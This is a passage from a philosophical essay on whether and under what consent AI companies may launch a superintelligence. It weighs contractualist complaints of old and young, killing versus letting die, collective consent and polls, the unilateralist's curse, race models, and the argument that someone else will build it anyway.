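At a 30% risk, the 25-year-old has a complaint against launching, but it doesn't follow that the launch is wrong. The 25-year-old would lose 2.5 expected years if somebody launched, while the 80-year-old would lose 11.6 if nobody did. Even the five-year-old would lose less from a launch than the 80-year-old would from never launching. If years are all that matter and everyone's years count equally, ex ante contractualism favours launching over never launching, up to a risk of about 33%.

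That limit is alarmingly high, but it holds only if there is no safer option. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 30% to 10%. The five-year-old would then lose 20 expected years if we launched now, with 66.5 instead of 86.5. The 80-year-old would still lose 11.6 if we waited, because she would die before the launch. The child now has the stronger complaint, so we should wait.

The 80-year-old may reasonably feel abandoned, since she is losing her only chance of a longer life. A contractualist can admit this and still say that every other choice would impose a greater loss on someone else. This justification doesn't depend on how many young people there are, because even a single child would have a stronger complaint than hers.

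Unequal access strengthens the complaint. A 25-year-old who would receive none of the new treatments loses from any launch. At a 5% risk, she loses 2.75 expected years, while the 80-year-old with access gains 18.6. If the only choices were launching without sharing and never launching, the younger woman's complaint would again be the weaker one. But if companies could share the treatments at little cost, she could reasonably reject any plan in which they didn't, because sharing would give her something to gain from the same risk of death.

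### Killing and letting die

All these calculations count a year of life lost to ageing the same as one lost to AI. Many philosophers would object that killing people is harder to justify than failing to save them. Suppose the driver on the way to hospital can save five passengers only by running over a man lying in the road. Most people think the driver must stop, even though the five will die.

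Decker suggests that extinction would only change the timing of deaths that were going to happen anyway, but the same is true of every murder. A company that launched a superintelligence which killed everyone would have caused those deaths, whereas a company that waited would not have caused people's later deaths from old age.

One way to allow for this is to count years that a failed launch takes away more heavily than years that a successful one would add. In the example with 20 extra years, this makes a large difference:

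| Weight on years lost through a failed launch | Highest risk for the 25-year-old | Highest risk for the 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 71% |
| 2 | 15% | 56% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 20% |

Giving killing more weight than letting die makes less difference if the gains are as large as Bostrom imagines. If people have an average of 40 years left without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, giving killing 10 times the weight lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe only from 97% to about 77%. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die, but that large benefits can outweigh it, may therefore accept a very dangerous launch.

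The extra weight is also harder to defend when the person in danger is the one who stands to gain. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient might kill her, but we don't tell him to count her death from the operation ten times as heavily as her death from the disease. He should do what gives her the best prospects, at least if he has no reason to think she would refuse. The man in the road gains nothing from the trip to hospital, so his death can't simply go into the same calculation as the passengers' lives.

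An 80-year-old facing a 20% risk resembles the patient, because she can expect to live much longer if the launch goes ahead. A young person with no access to the benefits can expect only to lose, like the man in the road. So the difference between killing and letting die undermines the comparison between deaths from ageing and deaths from AI mainly where the company is endangering some people for the sake of others.

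### Harm that nobody intends

AI developers don't intend to kill anyone, and many philosophers think intending harm is worse than causing it as a side effect of something good. In war, for example, they distinguish bombing civilians to terrorise a population from bombing a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die. But they usually also require that the good be large enough to justify the harm and that the people responsible try to avoid it.

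Thomson and McCarthy used intention to explain the difference between Russian roulette and making toast. A man who plays roulette on a sleeping person means to put that person at risk, while a neighbour making toast only wants breakfast. Smith replies with a case in which a man's toaster is broken and somebody offers him a slice of toast if he will play low-risk roulette on the sleeper. This man wants only toast, but he is hardly better than someone who wants to create the danger. The act is so bad because he is willing to risk a life for so little.

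Smith's example shows that developers can't defend a launch with good intentions alone. They also have to show that the benefits are important enough and that there is no safer way to get them. Someone who hopes to cure disease has a much better defense than someone who wants toast. But a drug company that knew its medicine would kill one patient in ten would still have to say more than that it wanted every patient to live.

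### What contractualists can say about extinction

Contractualists don't add up different people's complaints, so ten million people's discomfort can't outweigh a serious harm to one person. But this also makes it hard for them to explain why killing eight billion people is worse than killing a few. A 10% chance of death gives a person the same complaint whether she faces it alone or along with everyone else.

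In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because nobody exists to complain of the lost births, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a harm to any particular person.

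These limits leave a strong case against a launch that kills everyone, since everyone alive has a personal reason to object to dying. But they remove the argument for waiting much longer for the sake of future generations. A contractualist would weigh the child's complaint against the 80-year-old's and would not add the trillions of future lives that dominate Bostrom's 2003 calculation.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge Finneron-Burns and Frick, who both deny that preventing future people's births makes causing extinction wrong. They point out that both arguments assume merely possible people cannot have a claim to exist. If they could, a contractualist would have to consider an enormous number of individuals with whole lives to lose, each of whom might have a stronger complaint than an 80-year-old who misses 20 extra years. But possible people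 would then also seem to have a complaint against couples who decide not to have children, which is hard to believe.

A contractualist can take some future people into account without accepting that claim. If a launch led to a dictatorship that tortured its subjects for centuries, those subjects would exist and could object to what was done to them. Contractualism therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to prevent lasting misery than to make sure more happy people are born.

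## Consent and who may decide

Bostrom's surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A patient hears the risks and can refuse the operation, but most people AI developers may endanger have no way to refuse.

Even in medicine, informed consent became dominant only during the twentieth century, when it replaced the assumption that "doctor knows best", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The Nuremberg Code, a response to cruel Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent essential in medical research. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) describes how people then proposed the same principle as a way to make technological risks legitimate.

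In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk from superintelligence whether or not she agreed to it, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. But compensating her would not excuse imposing the risk without her consent, just as waiving the fee would not excuse a surgeon who operated on a patient without her permission.

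Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate system to counter climate change, raises a similar problem. A country that sprayed reflective particles into the stratosphere would affect everyone on Earth, and nobody could opt out. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* gives two reasons to care about consent. Many political philosophers think a decision is legitimate only if one can justify it to the people it affects. Exposing someone to significant danger without their consent also seems wrong unless there is a special justification.

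### A veto for everyone

If developers needed informed consent, as surgeons do, they would have to explain the danger to every person on Earth and could proceed only if everyone agreed. Häggström reports that Sven Ove Hansson thinks nothing less counts as informed consent, because people would lose the right to opt out. But Hansson concludes that informed consent is the wrong standard for decisions about whole groups, partly because nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group.

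Giving every person a veto would block even a very safe launch. If each of eight billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of refusing because of a misunderstanding, the chance that at least one would refuse would be 99.97%.

Häggström adds that if every engineering project needed unanimous consent, the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. That is a good reason not to give everyone a veto over railways and power stations, but a weaker reason to deny them one over superintelligence. A rule that required unanimous consent only for projects with at least a 1% chance of killing everyone would have blocked few, if any, of the technologies people use today.

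Asking everyone raises other difficulties. Wong points out that consent is valid only if people understand what they are agreeing to, which is hard when scientists themselves are deeply uncertain. Consent must also be voluntary, which is doubtful if people can't opt out, and future generations can't consent at all.

### Consent without asking

Some people infer consent from what others already do. On this model, which Wong calls implied consent, someone who accepts one risk also consents to others of a similar kind and size. To use this argument, an AI developer would have to find a comparable danger that people already accept. It might point out that people drive and fly, or that hundreds of millions of them use chatbots.

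Wong objects that the model needs an objective measure of risk, and that people may not apply the same values in one part of life as in another. The model also lets experts infer everyone else's consent without speaking to them. The comparison is hard to make for AI, since nobody accepts a 10% chance of human extinction in ordinary life. Asking a chatbot for a recipe does not mean accepting that danger, just as buying petrol does not mean agreeing to a war over oil, and the girl in Azerbaijan has not used a chatbot at all.

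Hypothetical consent depends on what people would agree to under specified conditions, such as being fully rational and well informed. A developer would have to show that people would accept the launch under those conditions, and on what terms.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's argument about how to share the gains from superintelligence suggests what terms people might hypothetically consent to, though the argument is not itself about hypothetical consent. Because nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, most people would gain from a kind of insurance that shares the wealth. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. Bostrom and colleagues also think most people would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. So a developer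 who relied on hypothetical consent would probably have to make a binding promise in advance to share both wealth and power.

But a promise I would have made is not a promise, and Wong notes that this casts doubt on whether hypothetical consent can make a decision legitimate. If the launch is justified because its terms are fair, consent adds nothing to the justification. People also disagree about what makes a life good. A transhumanist and a monk might both be rational and well informed and still disagree about whether a thousand-year life is worth any risk.

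In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Someone who trusts Bostrom's calculations could reply that people are confused about what they want. Häggström calls this reply paternalistic. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to offer people very long lives.

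His prediction is a guess, and people who fall seriously ill do accept dangerous treatments they would once have refused. But doctors rely on what a patient would want mainly when she is unconscious and they can't ask her. Most adults can answer for themselves, so a developer has little excuse for guessing.

### Consent by vote

A group can also consent collectively, through a vote or its representatives. The philosopher Jukka Varelius, among others, has explored this idea as an alternative to consent from each individual. Wong notes that it remains controversial, especially because it is unclear what would justify treating a group's decision as the consent of its members.

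He also describes a related proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer about geoengineering decisions. On their view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. An AI developer who accepted this standard would have to ask such institutions for permission and cancel the launch if they refused.

In his 2025 paper, Häggström calls for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and says that none of this exists. He thinks AI companies need democratic consent even if they avoid catastrophe, because success would still transform work and the rest of society. In his reply to Bostrom and Amodei, he accepts that requiring everyone's consent might be going too far, and asks instead for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

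If 60% of the world agreed to build advanced AI, 3.2 billion people would still face the danger without having agreed to it. The majority can't consent for them, just as a patient's neighbours can't authorise her operation by voting for it. Collective consent can therefore give someone the authority to decide without making the decision fair to each person, which is what contractualists care about. For example, a majority might vote to launch an AI whose benefits it planned to keep for itself.

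Adults would also be voting on behalf of children. Roughly three in ten people alive are under 18, and they generally have the most years to lose if a launch kills everyone. Parents would presumably think of their children when they voted, but no voter would be required to consider children's interests.

#### What to vote on, and when

Hansson's main objection to using informed consent outside medicine is that it asks the public to accept or reject a finished proposal. He thinks people should take part in the whole decision, including which options to consider. A ballot on advanced AI that offered only "launch now" and "never launch" would leave out waiting for a safer system, which might be what most voters wanted.

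A vote just before the launch would also come late. Wong cites the worry that research into geoengineering builds institutional momentum towards using it. An AI company that had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a superintelligence would have strong reasons to campaign for a yes vote, and the superintelligence might be unusually good at helping it persuade voters.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost anybody into almost anything. They argue that if such an AI existed, a person's agreement would no longer be enough to make most transactions acceptable. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal on their behalf. The same problem would affect a vote on whether a company should launch an advanced AI. If the company's own AI wrote the campaign, a large majority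 in favour might show only that the AI was persuasive.

#### Is Bostrom ignoring consent?

Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" in his 2026 paper on timing, and thinks this suggests a shockingly elitist mindset. The complaint is fairer as a description of the paper than as a judgment of Bostrom, who had discussed consent with Dafoe and Flynn six years earlier. The 2026 paper is about whether a launch would benefit people, not who may order it.

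In the online discussion of that paper, Bostrom said that the process that determines the outcome will probably be neither morally optimal nor as legitimate as it could be. He therefore thought the main question might be how different people should try to influence it. His forecast is plausible, but someone who runs an AI company helps determine how legitimate the process is, so they can't excuse themselves by predicting that it will be illegitimate.

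### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people will develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions are needed. Scientists can judge whether a system is likely to kill people, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger everyone else should face. The public may be entitled to decide that, but could approve a launch without realising how dangerous it was.

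The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, which public has to agree, or how to measure its agreement. Häggström's solid majority of the world's population is one way to define public agreement. A government might prefer a much weaker definition, such as a favourable opinion poll in its own country.

### What the polls show

So far, polls do not suggest that the public consents to building superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it published the statement. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

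In January 2025, YouGov asked more than 2,300 British adults similar questions for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty percent supported a law against developing AI smarter than humans, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

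Campaigners paid for the American and British surveys, and the wording probably helped produce the answers they wanted. People easily agree that developers should prove something safe first, especially if the question doesn't mention those who might die during the delay. Pew's question is more neutral and was asked in more of the world, but people who worry about AI in daily life may be thinking of their jobs rather than extinction. None of these surveys asked people what risk of extinction they would accept for a given chance of a much longer life.

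Survey answers might also change with the wording. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, note that whether ordinary people agree with experts about extinction depends heavily on how a survey frames the question. They want citizens to deliberate as well as answer surveys, since people may change their minds after hearing and discussing the arguments.

Even a perfect poll would not give a developer consent. A woman who tells a pollster that she approves of heart surgery has not agreed to an operation, because she doesn't expect her answer to authorise anything and the pollster has not told her the risks. But a poll can show that consent is missing. If a company says the public wants it to build superintelligence as fast as possible, but only one American in twenty wants that, the company is wrong about the American public.

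### When one developer is enough

The other reason not to leave the decision to individual developers is that any one of them might make a mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several people share a good aim, and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. The step goes ahead if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the decision rests with whoever is most optimistic. If the step is harmful, that person has probably made the biggest mistake.

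"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

Suppose five AI developers each have a system that is too dangerous to launch, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its system safe enough and launching it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so humanity faces a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead.

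If the developers agreed to launch a system only when most of them thought it was safe, they would be much less likely to launch a dangerous one. But if they all had to agree, they would often hold back a safe system. The table assumes that each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system to be dangerous.

| Who must judge the launch safe | Chance that a dangerous launch goes ahead | Chance that a safe launch is blocked |
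|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A universal veto has the same weakness as the last row of the table, with eight billion people in place of five. Still, allowing a catastrophic launch is a worse mistake than blocking a safe one, because developers can reconsider a blocked launch but nobody can undo extinction. That is a reason to require more than a simple majority to approve a launch.

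The figures depend on the developers making their mistakes independently. In practice they read the same research and train their systems in similar ways. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a dangerous launch would be 10% under every rule, and a vote among them would not help. Consulting people who think differently, such as critics of the industry, would then be more useful.

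Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their evidence and give some weight to one another's views. Yudkowsky's early plan to continue in secret if governments banned AI went against this advice. People working in secret hear fewer objections, and under such a plan they go ahead precisely when most other people think they shouldn't.

### Have governments authorised the risk?

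AI companies could reply that elected governments know about the danger and have chosen not to stop them. In a representative democracy, citizens elect governments, which set up regulators, and most people accept the results without voting on each new aeroplane or medicine. Wong suggests that people who favour this kind of democracy may be satisfied if citizens would consent to the institutions, even if nobody asks them about each decision.

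Aircraft makers and drug companies need a regulator's approval before they sell a new product. A drug company can't claim that its drug is approved merely because the regulator hasn't banned it. Similarly, if no law forbids the launch of an advanced AI system, the company may have a legal right to go ahead, but no public body has judged that the benefits justify the danger.

The United States came closest to an official decision on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names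 National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

The accord may let outsiders check what the companies do, but it is voluntary, so it mostly leaves the companies to decide how much risk to take. An auditor can report whether a company followed its own rules, but that does not give the auditor authority to accept a 10% chance of extinction on the public's behalf.

Even if Congress passed a law explicitly allowing a company to launch a superintelligence, it would represent only about 4% of the world's population. Someone in Azerbaijan, for example, can't vote in American elections. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer propose that the institutions that make decisions about geoengineering must represent everyone affected. Applying that standard to superintelligence would probably require an international agreement. Such an agreement would be imperfect too, since many governments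 don't represent their own citizens well.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the transition to superintelligence could happen much faster than countries usually negotiate and ratify treaties, so they think institutions may need to be able to act quickly. This is a reason to start negotiating early. A company that moves too fast for any government to keep up has helped create the emergency it might later use as an excuse.

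### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Governments often seek advice about these dangers from researchers who study existential risk. Cremer and Kemp object that a small group's values dominate that field. They argue that its most influential approach combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that there should be as much happiness as possible, however many people it takes.

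Few people hold even one of these views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Men gave 90% of the 760 responses to a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members. The field depends on a handful of very rich donors, and its main research centres are at a few elite universities or near San Francisco.

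Cremer and Kemp accept that none of this shows the views are false, but the views affect what the researchers count as a catastrophe. Under one of Bostrom's definitions, an existential catastrophe includes any future in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. Many people would be glad to live in a world that stayed peaceful and equal for a billion years without much new technology, but by this definition its inhabitants would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts the definition will think that never building superintelligence may itself be a disaster.

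Cremer and Kemp therefore want citizens' assemblies and a wider range of researchers to help decide which risks are worth taking. They think this would also lead to better decisions, citing Hong and Page's finding that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of people who are individually more accurate but think alike. But that finding helps most when everyone agrees on what a good solution would be, and people who disagree about whether to launch a superintelligence often don't agree on that.

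Their more convincing argument is that democracy offers some protection against experts with extreme theories, because voters are unlikely to approve a policy that may kill a large share of them. But citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and some people complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A world vote might therefore reject a superintelligence that would have saved billions of lives.

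#### Stopping without consent

Someone with a fatal illness could object that a ban is also imposed without her consent. She didn't choose to have governments block research that might save her, and she may die before they change their minds. If developers must ask the girl in Azerbaijan before they launch, perhaps governments should also ask people who are dying before they delay the technology.

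The objection is right that no option has everyone's agreement. Whatever happens, some people will live or die because of a decision they opposed. So the argument that nobody consented can't settle the matter by itself, and a fair procedure should give dying people a say.

But the two complaints differ. Suppose a company has an experimental drug that might cure a dying man, but can give it to him only by putting it in the city's water supply, where it might kill everyone. He has a strong claim to our help, and we can reasonably regret that we can't give him the drug, but he has no right to have the company put it in everyone's water. If his neighbours refuse, he is left with the illness he already had, whereas the company would be exposing them to a new danger.

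The case changes if the neighbours are dying as well, as Bostrom thinks all of us are. Most people might then choose the drug if they understood the odds, but that is a reason to ask them. Someone with months left and someone with seventy years may reasonably give different answers.

The dying man's complaint becomes stronger if the city keeps refusing after researchers have found a safe way to treat him, or if it never funds the search for one. A government that bans superintelligence for safety has similar duties to people who may not survive the wait. It should pay for safety research and for ordinary medicine that might help them sooner, and it should let voters reconsider the ban when the evidence changes.

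## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A developer can admit that the public never agreed to the risk from advanced AI and still say that refusing to build it would protect nobody. Other companies are working on the same technology. If one of them is going to launch a superintelligence anyway, people face the danger whatever this developer does, and they may be safer if somebody careful gets there first. Shane Legg said much the same to Yudkowsky in 2008. The argument has four steps:

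1. Somebody will build advanced AI, whatever we do.
2. We are more careful than our rivals, so a catastrophe is less likely if we are among the leaders.
3. Joining a dangerous project is permissible if it makes everyone safer.
4. So it is permissible for us to build advanced AI, and perhaps wrong not to.

Someone can accept this argument without thinking that the benefits of AI are worth the danger. Even a person who wishes nobody would build superintelligence could join a company that is building it, hoping to make a bad situation less bad.

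### Total risk and marginal risk

Total risk is humanity's overall chance of catastrophe, and marginal risk is how much one developer changes that chance. Suppose the chance would be 20% without one careful firm. The firm helps if its safer methods lower the chance to 18%, but does harm if the competition it adds raises the chance to 22%, however careful it is with its own systems.

Even a small reaction from rivals can make a helpful firm harmful. Suppose a firm has a 30% chance of launching first, and its launch would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, against 20% for a rival's. If the rivals don't react, the firm's entry lowers the total risk from 20% to 17%. But the extra competition may make them hurry. If that raises the risk of a rival's launch to about 21%, the total is 18%, and if it raises it to about 27%, the total is 22%. The firm stops helping when the risk of a rival's launch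 reaches about 24%, so in this case even a firm half as risky as its rivals makes things worse if it increases their risk by just over a fifth.

If the total risk is 18%, there is still a 3% chance that the careful firm itself kills everyone, which amounts to 240 million expected deaths. The firm has to defend itself by arguing that expected deaths from all the companies together would be 160 million higher without it.

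That defence also compares founding the firm only with doing nothing. The founders could instead have done safety research elsewhere, advised a government or campaigned for a joint slowdown. If they could have brought the risk down to 15% that way, founding the firm left it three percentage points higher than it could have been, even though the firm reduced it from 20% to 18%.

Nobody can rerun history without a particular company, but some evidence would help to show which way its influence goes.

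| What to look at | Suggests that the firm lowers the total risk | Suggests that it raises the total risk |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals copy | Its safety methods | Mostly its products and its ways of making systems more capable |
| How rivals respond to its releases | They finish their planned tests | They release sooner and cut tests |
| Where its staff and money came from | Less careful developers | Outside the field |
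| What it does with a lead | It holds back systems that worry it | It tries to get further ahead |
| What it asks governments for | Rules that would cost it money | No rules, or rules that mainly burden others |

Anthropic relies more openly than any other company on the claim that it lowers the total risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety techniques and compete with it to look responsible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

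This is evidence of influence, but it comes from the person with the most reason to believe it, and becoming interested in a practice isn't the same as adopting it. Amodei concedes the main objection, which is that a leading company speeds up the whole field even though it also has more influence on other companies.

The industry's history gives some reason to worry about this argument. As Häggström retells it, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic and later xAI. Each group could have argued that the world needed one more developer with better intentions, and the result was more developers racing. The people most likely to found such a company are those who think most highly of their own judgement, which is a form of the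 unilateralist's curse.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

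In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

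The calculation is simplest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n.

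The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by reducing safety.

What the teams know about one another also matters. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with μ = 2 and e = 1, the highest enmity they consider.

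| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are, because they can tell when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak will cut precautions to have any chance of winning. In a model of the race where every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by e, a measure of how much teams mind a rival winning. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes few precautions.

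The pattern has exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability but 42% if everything is public. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If skill matters a great deal (μ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

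Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team responds to pressure in the same way, so a newcomer in their model cuts corners as readily as the others. They also leave out the spread of safety techniques from one team to another. The model therefore doesn't rule out that a particular firm is different, but it implies that a firm claiming to be different has to prove it would keep up its precautions with a rival close behind. They also recommend that teams merge and build trust, so a founder who wants to reduce the risk should have a good reason for starting a new company instead of joining an existing one.

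### Acts that make no difference

Suppose that somebody really will build advanced AI anyway. It is still unclear whether that would excuse the people who build it.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagines a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits, feeling guilty, each take a single bean from every villager. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a tiny share of a large harm should still count in proportion to its size.

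An engineer's work can matter even if it is a tiny part of the project. If it raises the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million, that is 80 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. But if the company would hire someone equally good the next day, her refusal saves nobody. Glover accepted that people who judge acts by their consequences must sometimes allow this excuse, but he thought they should first look for side effects. A resignation may alert the public or encourage colleagues to leave, and the replacement may be less able.

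Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to look at each act separately. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. The man would have died anyway without either one of the shots, so if we look only at the difference each person made, neither harmed him. Parfit replies that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

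Suppose five companies are building advanced AI, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if they all race, 19% if any one stops alone and 5% if they all stop. Each company can say that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by only one percentage point, yet together they are responsible for fifteen. On Parfit's view, they can't escape that responsibility by blaming one another.

A careful firm has a better defence than the gunmen do. It claims to make the victims safer by taking part, like a passenger who grabs the wheel from a drunk driver. Parfit's argument rebuts only the excuse that taking part makes no difference, so the firm's defence depends on whether it lowers the total risk.

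#### Integrity and complicity

Bernard Williams doubted that improving the outcome is enough to settle what a person should do. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he describes George, a chemist who needs work to support his family. A laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams objects that this reasoning treats George as a mere channel between other people's projects and their results, and ignores his special responsibility for his own actions. He argues that requiring George to act against his deepest convictions is an attack on his integrity.

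George's position is close to that of a worried engineer at an AI company. Williams gives her a good reason to refuse, since she need not spend her life on a project she thinks is wrong merely because someone worse would take her place. It is less clear that he gives her a duty to refuse, because she might also be deeply convinced that she should be wherever she can prevent the most harm. The objection hardly applies to Amodei, who wants the technology to exist and began working on it in the hope of curing diseases.

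In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bomber crews who destroyed Dresden in 1945. No single crew made much difference to the firestorm, but Kutz holds each of them accountable because they knowingly took part in a common project. The staff of a single AI company share a project in this way, but rival companies don't, since each would like the others to fail.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that complicity is sometimes the right choice. One of their cases is the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. The killers controlled the camps and used aid to regain their strength, but the camps also held many people who would have died without aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other sections stayed for a time. Aid workers who stayed contributed to something terrible to save the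 people they could, and reasonable people disagreed about whether staying was right.

The aid workers have a stronger defence in one respect, because they had not helped to create the killers' power, whereas an AI company that cites the race as its reason for building is also taking part in it. If the company wants to use the same defence, it should be doing what it can to end the race and be ready to leave if its presence turns out to make things worse.

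### The developers' reasons

Häggström suggests four explanations of why companies build systems that their own leaders call dangerous:

- They think that someone else will do it if they don't.
- Each company believes it matters to all of humanity that it gets there before the others.
- Their culture has a macho confidence that they can solve alignment in time.
- They face short-term pressure from the market and within the company.

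He quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible" as an example of the thought that someone else will do it. He thinks all four explanations are true and that none is automatically an excuse. In his view, someone who combines the thought that others will do it with the pull of the market behaves like a player who always betrays the other in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

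Häggström is right that explaining an act doesn't excuse it. But a company's belief that it makes everyone safer would be at least a partial excuse if the belief were true and well supported, so critics have to dispute the evidence for that belief as well as the company's motive.

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic justified its existence by arguing that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need to work with such models to solve them. This argument supports having access to the best models more strongly than it supports selling them, although selling them pays for building the next ones. Anthropic also said that it had held back an early version of Claude, its own model, in 2022 because it did not want to speed up the field.

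*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, calls humanity's passage through the danger from powerful AI inevitable. Amodei argues that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is untenable because the recipe for powerful AI is too simple, and authoritarian states would carry on if companies in democracies slowed down. Semafor summarised his position as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He acknowledges that the money at stake is a trap. Quartz observed that the essay also reads as a positioning statement, since Amodei heads a leading AI company.

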